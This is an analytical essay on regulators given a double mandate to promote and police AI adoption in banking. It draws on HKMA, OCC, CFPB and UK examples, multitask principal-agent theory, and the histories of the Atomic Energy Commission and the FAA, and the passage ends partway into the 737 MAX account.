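# Supervisors told both to promote and to police AI adoption

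## What it means to promote and to police at once

Supervisors are public bodies that oversee firms under rules they can enforce. Bank regulators are the most familiar kind. Their examiners inspect firms, write findings and propose ratings or sanctions. Supervisors work under a safety mandate, a duty to prevent harm to consumers, the financial system or the public. Governments sometimes also give a supervisor a promotion mandate, a duty to encourage an industry, its growth or its use of a technology. A supervisor with both has a double mandate. Double mandates have a long and disputed history in nuclear power, oil and finance, and the dispute has revived because governments have asked regulators to help speed up the adoption of artificial intelligence (AI).

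Hong Kong's bank supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), has both duties. *Banking Stability* describes the safety and stability of the banking system as a key HKMA objective. The HKMA's *Fintech Promotion Blueprint*, published in February 2026, is a plan to "accelerate A.I. adoption" in the city's financial industry. Under the heading "The Results", the HKMA reported that AI adoption among banks had grown from 59% in 2022 to 75% in 2025. It wants most banks to reach an "Advanced" level of financial technology, at which new tools substantially change how a bank works, and it will track the plan's progress with indicators. Carmen Chu, who introduces the plan's aims, is the HKMA's executive director for banking supervision.

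Suppose an HKMA examiner reviews a bank's AI lending model. The model predicts defaults well, but it turns down one group of applicants more often than others, and nobody at the bank can fully explain why. A critical finding might lead the bank to withdraw the model, which would reduce the AI adoption that the HKMA presents as a success. The HKMA treats its two aims as compatible. Its head of enforcement, Raymond Chan, told a forum in 2026 that it would never accept a bank's excuse that the machine had caused a control failure, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). People disagree about whether the examiner would still hesitate to make that finding, or would know more about lending models because the HKMA works with banks that build them.

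### How an examination works

A promotion mandate can affect supervision only where the supervisor's staff have a choice to make; it cannot change what a lending model does. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, sets out the sequence in which its staff face these choices in *Bank Supervision Process* (2018).

American law requires regular full-scope examinations of banks, so when the OCC's examiners plan their work, they mainly decide what to examine and how closely. For each bank, an examiner in charge writes a strategy that sets the objectives, the activities, and the number of working days and level of experience they need. The strategy depends on the bank's risk profile, the OCC's annual operating plan and its current priorities. A mandate to promote AI could probably influence examinations most at this planning stage.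 An agency that regards AI mainly as an opportunity might schedule two days for a lending model that needs ten, and no one would know what its examiners had missed. But an agency with a strong interest in AI might equally send its best technical staff.

Before the visit, the examiner in charge reviews customer complaints, discusses the scope with the bank's managers, sends a letter requesting documents and assigns the team. The wording of the request matters for AI because an examiner can ask for the bank's own validation report, or for the data and the model.

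Testing then proceeds in layers. Examiners complete a core assessment, add expanded procedures where they see cause, and move on to verification if they still doubt the bank's audit, controls or risk management. Each step up is a judgement, and much can depend on it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency whose sole mission was to protect consumers of financial products, gave an example in *Supervisory Highlights* (2025). Its examiners analysed who received credit from credit card lenders and at what price, and found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white ones. They then used open-source debiasing tools to build alternative models, keeping each lender's credit strategy and learning algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, an alternative appeared able to narrow the gap meaningfully while predicting defaults about as well. The examiners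 directed the lenders to search for such alternatives and to document the business need that each model served.

The CFPB found car lenders using models with more than a thousand input variables, some of them "alternative data" that lenders have not traditionally used and that can stand in for race or sex. The lenders had also not checked that the reasons they gave rejected applicants were accurate. The HKMA's *Transformation of Hong Kong's Banking Sector under "Fintech 2025"* (2025) lists faster lending through alternative data among the benefits that customers already enjoy. The same feature of a model can be a benefit or a sign of a problem, and the examiner has to work out which. That takes technical competence, meaning the ability to find, understand and correctly judge faults in the systems a firm uses. This is not the same as having a large staff or good degrees. The CFPB's teams included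 data scientists, and a team without them could have gone no further than reading the lenders' own reports.

Examiners then write findings. The OCC's main instrument is the "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a formal notice that states the concern, its cause, its likely consequence, the corrective action and the bank's commitment to carry it out. The OCC had deliberately limited examiners' discretion over MRAs. They could not hold one back while managers tried to fix the problem, or begin with a gentle recommendation and turn it into an MRA later.

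The limits have since moved in the other direction. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, finished a rule that narrows the grounds for formal findings (*Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*, 2026). It took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Under the proposed standard, which the agencies adopted with some modifications, an MRA requires either an actual breach of banking law or an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to, or threatens a material loss to the insurance fund. Examiners can still make informal observations about lesser weaknesses. Supporters of the change complained that a high share of findings concerned non-financial matters and took up more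 and more of bank employees' time. Opponents answered that poor policies and procedures are often early signs of financial trouble, which examiners would now have to leave alone. The OCC and FDIC replied that this did not match their experience as supervisors. Under the new standard, thin documentation of an AI lending model would seldom justify an MRA unless the examiner could tie it to a material loss or an illegal outcome.

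The examiner then recommends a composite rating and ratings for components such as capital, management and liquidity, and the supervisory office above the examiner assigns the final ones. If a sound bank leaves problems uncorrected, the OCC can take informal enforcement action, and it can issue formal orders when the problems are severe or repeated. Examiners may recommend fines, but they must involve the supervisory office and the OCC's lawyers. At later stages, more of the decision therefore rests with people close to the agency's leadership, who are also responsible for any promotion goal. In OCC (2026), the release that accompanied the August rule, the agency also proposed dividing legal violations into "substantive" and "technical" ones, with a route outside the MRA for the technical ones. Under the proposal, an examiner who found that a lender had never validated its stated reasons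 for refusing loans would have to decide whether the violation was substantive or technical.

Examiners have also lost a standard for judging AI models. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risk of faulty models. According to the OCC's notice of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, and banks that depart from it will face no supervisory criticism. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. None of these American changes rests on a duty to promote AI, but they show that an agency's leaders can widen or narrow every examiner's discretion at once. A promotion mandate could take effect that way as easily as through one examiner's reluctance to write a finding.

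### The forms a double mandate takes

Double mandates differ a great deal in legal strength. From the strongest to the weakest:

- Equal statutory goals. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power and also ensure its safety until Congress split it in 1974, a history that Christopher Carrigan, in *Structured to Fail?*, sets beside more recent regulatory breakups.
- A secondary objective, which a body pursues only as far as its primary objectives allow. Britain's main financial regulators have had one for growth and international competitiveness since 2023.
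- A duty to have regard, which obliges a body to consider something when it decides. Britain's Growth Duty requires many regulators to consider the desirability of economic growth.
- An innovation office, a unit inside a regulator that advises firms on bringing new technology to market. Such units often run a regulatory sandbox, where selected firms test products under the regulator's eye, and the HKMA has one for generative AI.
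- Informal political pressure, with no change in the law. In January 2026 British ministers wrote to regulators asking each to publish a plan for enabling "safe AI-powered innovation" by May, in the UK government's *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (2026).

A requirement's legal strength is a poor guide to its practical effect. The ministers also asked regulators to report every year on the innovation and growth they had enabled, with "transparent metrics". The idea came from the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, which recommended making such reports compulsory. Lawyers at Bird & Bird concluded in *What is the impact of the new "AI Opportunities Action Plan"* that the focus for regulators had shifted "from them regulating AI to promoting AI". The ministers' letter is milder and treats public confidence in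 safety as a condition of adoption. Even so, the request reached bodies far from finance, including the Office of Rail and Road, which regulates safety on Britain's railways and answered with an action plan, ORR (2026). A regulator can satisfy a duty to have regard with a paragraph in a decision, but ministers who influence its budget and appointments will read its yearly figures, so the reporting request may affect it more.

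American experience supports the point about appointments. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulators, gives the example of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law against discrimination at work. The number of lawsuits it filed fell almost at once when President Reagan appointed a pro-industry general counsel in 1981, and rose just as abruptly when the counsel left.

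### Three positions

Some people want to separate the two jobs. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, US Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said that the Minerals Management Service, which both leased seabed for drilling and policed the drillers, had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and must be divided. A year later, after the Fukushima accident, Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, called for the nuclear safety agency to leave the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Structural separation can also mean walled-off units within one agency. According to Carrigan and Poole, researchers and practitioners generally recommend splitting agencies whose missions compete, because staff with a single purpose know what their work is for and politicians can see more easily what each agency is doing. The drawbacks are duplicated administration and less sharing of information.

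Others accept giving both duties to one agency but want safety to come first. Carrigan and Poole describe how the FDIC coped with the American savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s largely by concentrating on the solvency of its insurance fund. But ranking goals gives an agency clarity whichever goal comes first. The US Forest Service, which had duties to protect land and to produce timber, long put timber first, and that priority kept its scattered rangers consistent. A legal text that ranks safety first will protect safety only if budgets, staff promotions and reporting follow the same order.

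The third camp holds that contact with an industry makes better supervisors. Its members most often cite evidence from central banking. At a congressional hearing in March 2010, Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, and Paul Volcker, a former chair, defended the Fed's power to supervise banks on the ground that its knowledge and expertise made it uniquely qualified. Supporters added that close dealings with banks gave the Fed better information for its other work. The parallel with AI is loose, because monetary policy is not promotion. But Carrigan finds support for a more general version of the argument in data on US agencies. He concludes that regulators with other important functions usually perform worse, but that combining even conflicting goals can still work better than dividing them among agencies, because the tasks that serve those goals may help each other.

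Some authorities also argue that in some uses, adopting AI is itself a safety measure. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, noted in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that a bank without AI may be less able to monitor and manage fraud. The HKMA made a similar point in *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), when it wrote to every bank in Hong Kong about using AI against money laundering. The argument is persuasive for fraud detection, where bank, customer and supervisor mostly want the same thing. It is weaker for lending, where a model can be profitable for the bank but unfair to the applicant.

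Much of the disagreement is about whether promotion and safety work are substitutes or complements. Two tasks are substitutes if more effort on one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. An examiner who spends hours helping banks in a sandbox has less time for testing, but may also learn how lending models fail. Sandbox work might also make the same examiner both better at spotting faults and less willing to write them up. A study that measured only knowledge, or only the number of findings, would miss part of this effect.

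### What kinds of evidence exist

Economic theory can show when one agency should hold two tasks, but not how often real agencies meet those conditions. Case histories show the order of events and how one led to another, but they are prone to hindsight, since governments tend to reorganise agencies after disasters and then blame the old design. Carrigan and Poole note that the Minerals Management Service's revenue collectors and safety staff worked in relative isolation, which weakens the popular account that collecting revenue corrupted the agency's oversight. Statistical comparisons of many agencies can test whether a pattern is general, but legislatures do not assign mandates at random, so differences between agencies may have other causes.

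Records of individual examiners, such as the ratings they give, come closest to the decisions that matter, although an examiner's incentives include much besides the agency's mandate. Parliamentary inquiries can question the people who run a double mandate, but those people have reasons to defend it. Researchers studying innovation offices can track the firms that received help, though it is harder to track what the regulator learned. Measuring examiners' technical competence directly would test whether contact with firms teaches them anything.

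AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, offer a further comparison. They usually lack enforcement powers, so they are not supervisors in the strict sense, but their work resembles a bank examiner's because they look for faults in systems whose makers know far more about them. A bank examiner has a legal right to see the books, whereas an institute generally depends on developers for access and so has a stronger reason to stay on good terms with them. Governments have also changed some institutes' remits within a few years of founding them, including that of the American body called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, so the same organisation can be compared before and after.

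## What theory predicts when one agency has two goals

Economists treat the double mandate as a case of the principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, gives work to another, the agent, and cannot see everything the agent does. A legislature is a supervisor's principal, and the supervisor's leaders are the principals of its examiners. Early models gave the agent a single task, so they dealt only with how hard the agent would work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks and asked how the agent would divide effort among them. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores may work harder, but they may also neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity or clear writing.

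Governments are particularly exposed to this problem. Tirole (1994) pointed out in *The Internal Organization of Government* that public bodies usually have several goals, that the weight of each is unclear, and that nobody can measure some of them.

### How an examiner divides effort

A simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has one examiner and two tasks. The examiner chooses an amount of safety effort, e1, and an amount of promotion effort, e2. Each unit of safety effort earns a reward b1, and each unit of promotion effort earns b2. The rewards need not be money. They can be praise, career advancement or professional pride. The effort costs the examiner

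½e1² + ½e2² + γe1e2

The squared terms make each extra hour on a task more tiring than the one before. The last term links the two tasks through γ (gamma), a number between −1 and 1. The tasks are substitutes if γ is positive and complements if it is negative.

The examiner adds effort on each task until the last unit costs as much as it earns. For safety that means b1 = e1 + γe2, and for promotion b2 = e2 + γe1. Solving the two equations together gives

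e1 = (b1 − γb2) / (1 − γ²)

The expression for e2 is the same with b1 and b2 swapped. The table shows the effect of raising the reward for promotion from 1 to 1.5 while keeping the reward for safety at 1.

| γ | Reward for promotion (b2) | Safety effort (e1) | Promotion effort (e2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
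| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.33 | 2.67 |

When the tasks are substitutes, safety effort halves even though the reward for it has not changed, and it would stop altogether if the reward for promotion reached 2. When the tasks are complements, the change that halved safety effort instead raises it from 2 to 2.33. People who want to separate the two jobs and people who want to combine them can therefore accept the same model and disagree only about the sign of γ, which theory cannot determine.

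In practice γ is a net effect, because the hours spent on promotion raise it and what examiners learn from that work lowers it. The balance probably varies by activity. Judging entries for a financial technology prize takes time and teaches an examiner little about how models fail, whereas watching a bank test a model for three months might teach a great deal. The balance may also change over time, since a tenth sandbox project is likely to teach examiners less than the first. Evidence that promotion helps or harms safety work at one agency therefore may not apply to another that promotes AI differently.

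Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the best incentives depend on whether tasks complement each other in the agent's own costs, and that complementarity in the benefits to the principal has no similar effect. Governments often argue, as British ministers did in their letter to regulators, that people will use only technology they trust. That may be right, but it is a claim about the benefits of having both safety and adoption, so it does not make γ negative. An examiner who is short of hours must still choose which goal to spend them on, however much the public gains from having both.

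The formula also leaves out direct conflict. In a review of the theory, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (2000) treat conflicts between tasks as a separate issue from competition for effort. The HKMA examiner's dilemma is one such conflict, because a critical finding can lower the adoption figure that the agency wants to raise. Suppose each unit of safety effort lowers that figure by an amount k. Safety effort then earns b1 − kb2 instead of b1, and the solution becomes

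e1 = (b1 − (γ + k)b2) / (1 − γ²)

With γ = −0.5 and k = 1, safety effort falls from 0.67 to 0.33 when the reward for promotion rises from 1 to 1.5. These figures are the same as in the substitutes case, even though the tasks are now complements. An examiner can learn a lot from promotion work and still examine less, because findings hurt the agency's adoption figures. Hiring more examiners relieves a shortage of hours but doesn't address this conflict. Taking adoption figures out of examiners' appraisals would address it.

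### Why rewards favour what officials can count

A supervisor can easily count the firms it has helped, the approvals it has granted and the share of banks that use AI, but not the harms it has prevented. If a lending model never treats applicants unfairly, nobody knows whether an examiner prevented the harm or the bank would have built a sound model anyway. A year with few harms may likewise be the result of good supervision or luck.

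In the model, when tasks do not affect each other, the best reward for each equals its value divided by one plus a noise term, which grows with the error in measuring performance and with the agent's dislike of risk. Suppose that a unit of either kind of work is worth 2 to the public, and that the noise term is 0.25 for promotion and 3 for safety. The best rewards are then 1.6 for promotion and 0.5 for safety, so a government that values the two equally would still reward promotion more than three times as strongly. If the tasks were instead substitutes, with γ at 0.5, the examiner would respond to these rewards by doing no safety work.

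Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that in such cases the principal should weaken the reward for the task it can measure. Suppose that nobody can measure safety effort and examiners do it out of professional pride, which is worth 1 to them per unit. Promotion is perfectly measurable, γ is 0.5, and a unit of either work is again worth 2 to the public. The best reward for promotion is then 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, half of what promotion is worth. If a unit of safety work is worth 3 instead, the best reward falls to 0.5. The examiner then does no promotion work, and the government might as well give promotion to someone else. If γ is −0.5 and both kinds of work are worth 2, the best reward rises to 3, more than promotion itself is worth, because doing more promotion work leads examiners to do more safety work too.

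The result is strongest when both tasks compete for the same attention and the essential one cannot be measured. The best contract is then a fixed wage, even if the agent does not mind risk. People will do some work for a fixed wage, and if they have no preference between the tasks, they will divide their work as instructed. Once the principal pays for the measurable task, they give it all their attention. This is a good argument for paying examiners flat salaries. It also counts against attaching consequences to the yearly innovation figures that British ministers have asked regulators to report. But publishing the figures does not tie pay to them, and a regulator's head can keep them out of examiners' appraisals.

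The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite for their theory comes from private firms. American electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food chains typically paid the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonuses, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants kept at least 90% of sales.

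Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied the theory to American federal agencies and concluded that they systematically neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. He calls the neglected goals "secondary", but not in the British legal sense, so a supervisor's safety mandate can be primary in law and secondary in Biber's sense. This neglect can occur even when industry has not captured the agency and its staff are not lazy. Officials who want exactly what the legislature wants may still drift towards measurable work, because the legislature cannot be sure of their motives and has to judge them by results.

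Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which could count timber easily but not wildlife. In the mid-1980s one researcher estimated that tracking yearly changes in one major bird species in one national forest could cost more than a million dollars a year. Congress had widened the Service's duties in 1960 and 1976 to cover wildlife and recreation, yet the Service kept increasing timber production into the 1980s and was slow to gather information on the spotted owl, which depended on old forests. The difficulty of measuring wildlife was only part of the explanation, because congressional committees and President Reagan were also pressing for more timber. An agency that neglects one of its goals may be doing what its principals want, whatever the statute says. Biber accepts this but argues that the Service's professional culture also contributed to the neglect.

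An agency can correct the tilt by measuring the neglected goal better. Biber doubts that many will, because agencies recruit and motivate staff around a main mission, and those staff have little interest in measuring anything else. Bank supervision offers a more hopeful example. The CFPB's examiners built alternative lending models that quantified a harm that would otherwise have gone undetected. Because leaders can reward only what someone can detect, technical competence may improve both safety work and the incentive to do it.

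### Careers and clear missions

Much of an examiner's reward comes later, through promotion or a job elsewhere, which gives examiners a reason to work hard now so that others will think them able. Economists call this motive career concerns. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models government officials this way. In the model, having several missions weakens officials' incentives, especially when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency actually pursues.

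Examiners can have less reason to work hard when outsiders do not know how they divide their time between safety and promotion. Suppose outsiders judge examiners by their results, which combine ability, effort and luck, and that ability and luck each have a variance of 1. Outsiders will credit half of any unexpectedly good result to ability, since 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so extra effort that improves the result by one unit improves the examiner's reputation by half a unit. If uncertainty about how the examiner divides time adds a variance of 2, outsiders will credit only 1/(1 + 1 + 2), or a quarter, to ability. Effort then does half as much for the examiner's reputation, so total effort can shrink even if nobody favours promotion over safety. In the multitask model, by contrast, a stronger reward for promotion moves effort from one task to another.

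Dewatripont and colleagues also found that officials have stronger incentives when they specialise, and that professionalisation gives an agency a sense of mission. A supervisor might use this by building a group of data scientists whose peers respect them for finding faults in models. They would then have a reason to look for faults even if the agency's appraisals ignored this work. But professionals can favour either goal, and at the Forest Service the foresters' training led them to favour timber.

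A further difficulty is that supervisors usually keep examination findings confidential but announce which firms have joined their sandboxes. An examiner who hopes to work for a bank or a technology company one day may therefore get more credit for a successful sandbox project than for a confidential finding. Judging how strong this incentive is would require evidence about examiners' actual choices.

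### Reasons to separate the jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how a manager should divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. In their model, the manager should never make both workers responsible for the same task, because each would then bear the risk that comes with being rewarded for it. The manager should give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker rewards and a lighter load. A supervisor organised this way would have an innovation office with targets and a separate group of examiners without any.

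A related result is that whether a principal should bar an activity depends little on how valuable the activity is. Even a valuable activity may be worth barring if it draws too much of the agent's attention. Someone can therefore support AI adoption and still want examiners to play no part in promoting it.

Neither result settles the dispute over double mandates. The analysis of how to divide tasks assumes that all tasks are substitutes and that managers can separate them freely. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge both limits and note that producing output and maintaining quality can't always be separated. Someone who believes that promotion work teaches examiners what they need to know has no reason to accept the conclusion, because the analysis assumes the opposite.

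Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave a reason for separation that does not depend on γ. A supervisor might have to decide whether to encourage a type of lending model, restrict it or leave its policy alone. Its leaders need evidence of both benefits and harms, but they cannot see how hard anyone has looked, so they can reward staff only according to the decision. Evidence for one side alone changes the policy, while strong evidence for both sides, or no evidence, leaves it as it was. An investigator who has searched hard on both sides may therefore look the same as one who has done nothing. An investigator who finds evidence for both sides may also be tempted to hide half of it.

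Suppose that searching one side costs the investigator 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3. Searching only one side then changes the policy with probability 0.3, and searching both changes it with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. The second search adds only 0.12 to the chance of a reward, so the reward must be at least 8.33 to justify it. The expected payment is then 3.5 for work that costs 2. If the supervisor instead appoints two advocates and rewards each one when the policy moves their way, each wins with probability 0.21 and needs a reward of 4.76. Their expected payments total 2, which equals the cost of the work. If a search succeeded at least half the time, no reward tied to the decision would persuade one person to search both sides.

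*Partisan Advocates*, a later extension, shows that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones when contracts can reward the information people provide as well as the decision. But the approach needs a neutral person to weigh the evidence. If an agency's head has already promised a minister faster adoption, two teams of advocates inside that agency will not get an impartial hearing. The two sides may also start unequal, because banks and technology companies already spend heavily on evidence that their models work. A supervisor with limited staff may therefore do more good by looking for harms.

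Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, studied capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees. They assumed that regulators may hide what they know in exchange for favours from a firm, and found that splitting oversight among several regulators can reduce this danger. Suppose a regulator's silence is worth 10 to a bank in some circumstances and 2 in others, and only a second regulator can observe which circumstances apply. A single regulator who saw everything could ask for a favour worth up to 10. A regulator who doesn't know which case applies, and wants to be sure the bank will accept, can ask for no more than 2. The government then needs a smaller reward to keep each regulator honest. Laffont and Martimort make clear that the result holds only if regulators make offers that the firm would accept in any circumstances.

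Politicians who call for separation after a scandal are often worried about capture, and they usually propose moving promotion to another agency. Laffont and Martimort's theory instead supports dividing the job of watching the firm among several supervisors. If one supervisor kept sole charge of safety after promotion moved elsewhere, the firm would have as much reason as before to offer it favours.

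### Reasons to keep them together

Carrigan argues that conflicting goals can depend on linked tasks, which fits bank supervision well. A supervisor that both encourages and checks banks' use of AI needs the same bank documents for both purposes, and probably the same scarce technical staff. Two agencies would have to request the documents twice or negotiate over sharing them. Carrigan adds that an agency can separate the staff working on each goal to make its priorities clearer, but then loses some of the benefit of close contact. Separating them therefore has some of the same drawbacks as having two agencies.

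In 2010, defenders of the US Federal Reserve's role in bank supervision argued that the information it gained helped it set monetary policy and decide when to act as lender of last resort, lending to banks in a crisis. Critics replied that the New York Fed had officials on site at Lehman Brothers and still failed to stop the investment bank from hiding its debts before it collapsed in 2008. They also feared that the Fed might set monetary policy to protect struggling banks and cover up its own mistakes as a supervisor. Congress left bank supervision with the Fed but created a vice chair to oversee it. It also moved consumer protection from the Fed and several other agencies into the new CFPB, which was formally part of the Fed. The Lehman case shows that access to information does not guarantee good supervision, but it does not show how much the Fed would have missed without supervisors.

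Information also has to reach the people who need it. The multitask model predicts learning for an examiner who does both jobs. If an agency's innovation office and its examiners work on different floors and rarely meet, the examiners learn little from the agency's double mandate. Carrigan and Poole note that the physical distance between divisions, the mix of professional backgrounds and the integration of internal systems can strengthen or undo the intended effects of the formal structure. Two separate agencies that exchange staff and share a database could learn more from each other than two units of one agency that do neither.

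A single agency can also settle conflicts more quickly. Biber argues that if separate agencies ran logging, mining, grazing and recreation in the same forest, they would need another body to coordinate them, and that body would face the original problem of having several goals. He cites Robert Kagan's study of plans to expand the Port of Oakland in California, where several agencies, each with a single goal, could block the project. Years of environmental reviews and lawsuits did not settle whether or how the port could dredge San Francisco Bay. In banking, one agency might urge a bank to use an AI model that another agency then orders it to withdraw. The head of a combined agency could resolve the disagreement before the bank received any instructions.

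When one agency settles a conflict between its goals internally, outsiders may never learn about the conflict or how it was settled. Two agencies that disagree in public have to give reasons, and each has reason to expose weaknesses in the other's case. The argument for settling conflicts internally is therefore strongest when speed matters and the decision is easy to reverse, and weaker when the harm would last and the people affected, such as rejected loan applicants, have no part in the discussion.

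Biber describes arrangements between these extremes. A legislature can leave both goals with one agency and let another comment on its decisions, as American wildlife agencies do when the federal energy regulator licenses dams. Or it can give the second agency power to enforce a minimum standard. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service so that their projects do not drive species to extinction, and members of the public can sue. Biber considers this probably the most effective way to make an agency take a neglected goal seriously, but it brings delay and litigation. If a consumer protection body had similar powers over a bank supervisor's AI programme, the supervisor would keep its knowledge and contacts. The consumer body would need its own technical staff, because it would have little basis for objecting to a lending model it could not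 test.

### Whether ranking the goals solves the problem

Legislatures often choose the cheaper remedy of ranking safety first in law. This helps when the two goals conflict in a single decision. An examiner who finds an illegal lending model knows to put safety first, and can cite the law if a superior objects. A clear ranking may also make the agency's mission clearer to outsiders, which matters in Dewatripont and colleagues' theory.

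But a statute that only ranks the two goals does not settle how examiners should divide their time between them. Biber notes that Congress appears to have put conservation ahead of visitors' enjoyment in the national parks, yet the National Park Service still has to decide how much tourist development is too much. If supervisors literally put safety first, they would never have time for promotion, because there is always another model to test, so in practice officials decide how much safety work is enough.

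A team that has 100 working days a year and needs 10 days to review a lending model can review 10 models a year. If its managers assign 30 of those days to a sandbox, it can review only 7. Three models then go unexamined, even if the examiners put safety strictly first in every review and nobody ever decided that promotion matters more. The sandbox would make up for this only if the team learned enough from it to cut the average review from 10 days to 7 without missing more faults. A regulator could check this by recording how long its reviews took and what the examiners found.

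The multitask model leads to the same conclusion. When γ is 0.5 and the reward for promotion rises from 1 to 1.5, safety effort stays at 0.67 only if the reward for safety rises from 1 to 1.25. An agency that is given a promotion goal, even one that the law ranks second, therefore needs to strengthen its incentives for safety work. If it does not, managers will still put safety first in the decisions that reach them, but the agency's work plan will not follow that ranking.

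An agency could protect testing time by setting a minimum number of testing days for each type of model, or by giving promotion its own budget and staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis supports this approach, since they found that restricting what agents may do can substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure. A minimum is easy to enforce because days are easy to count. But an examiner can spend ten days reading a bank's own validation report without testing the model, so the agency would still need a way to judge whether its examiners had used the time well.

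## Case histories of agencies that lost or regained a promotion goal

Governments have several times removed a promotion goal from a safety regulator, usually after a disaster, and a few have recently begun to restore such goals. Researchers can compare an agency before and after these changes, because the industry and most of the staff stayed the same. If the promotion goal had been weakening safety work, that work should have improved once the goal was removed.

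### The Atomic Energy Commission, 1954 to 1974

In 1954 the US Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the country's weapons and reactor programmes, both to encourage companies to build reactors and to license those reactors in a way that protected the public.

The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it would be safe. The commissioners, who were responsible for both duties, issued a construction permit anyway and kept the advice from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish the panel's advice and to hold hearings. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though without harm to the public.

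In 1961 the AEC put its licensing staff under a director of regulation, who reported to the commissioners and not to the manager in charge of development. This gave the licensing staff their own chain of command 13 years before Congress split the agency, but they had no research money of their own. The division that developed reactors controlled the budget for the research they needed on whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work after a main pipe broke. That division gave priority to a new type, the breeder reactor. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water never reached the model core. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own staff and laboratory scientists testified that its new cooling rules rested on weak evidence.

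The AEC's laboratories knew more about reactors than anyone else in the country, but its licensing staff got that knowledge only to the extent that the development division chose to pay for it. The AEC therefore offers only partial support for the view that promoting a technology gives an agency the knowledge to regulate it.

By the early 1970s the AEC had lost the trust of the courts and of many scientists, and the oil embargo of October 1973 strengthened President Nixon's case for an agency devoted to developing energy. The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 split up the AEC, though no accident had prompted it. The Act gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which also got its own research office, and nearly everything else to a development agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

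In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found signs that the AEC's old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's practices. It concluded that the NRC could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with the organisation, staff and attitudes it then had. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC and had presumably brought their habits with them.

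A later episode is harder to blame on what the NRC inherited from its predecessor, because by then the agency had gone 27 years without a promotion goal. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio so that its owner could look for cracks, but their managers let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the managers had acted largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

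### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost most of its promotion goal but kept its structure, so its history comes closest to showing the effect of changing only the mandate. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 had directed the agency to promote and develop civil aviation as well as regulate its safety.

ValuJet, a low-cost airline, started flying in 1993 with two aircraft and had about 50 by early 1996. In February 1996 FAA staff suggested in an internal memo that the agency consider making the airline prove again that it was fit to fly. The agency had not done so by 11 May, when a ValuJet jet crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. Workers had loaded old oxygen generators, which become very hot when they go off, into the cargo hold, where the generators started a fire. The National Transportation Safety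 Board, which investigates crashes, had urged the FAA in 1988 to require fire protection in such holds, but the FAA had declined because it judged that the cost would exceed the benefit.

Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to end the FAA's double mandate, and in October 1996 Congress largely did. It put safety first among the matters the FAA must consider and removed the duty to promote air commerce, but kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address a public perception of conflict and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

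Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus jet. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far as first planned, and had it rely on a single sensor. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the extension and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

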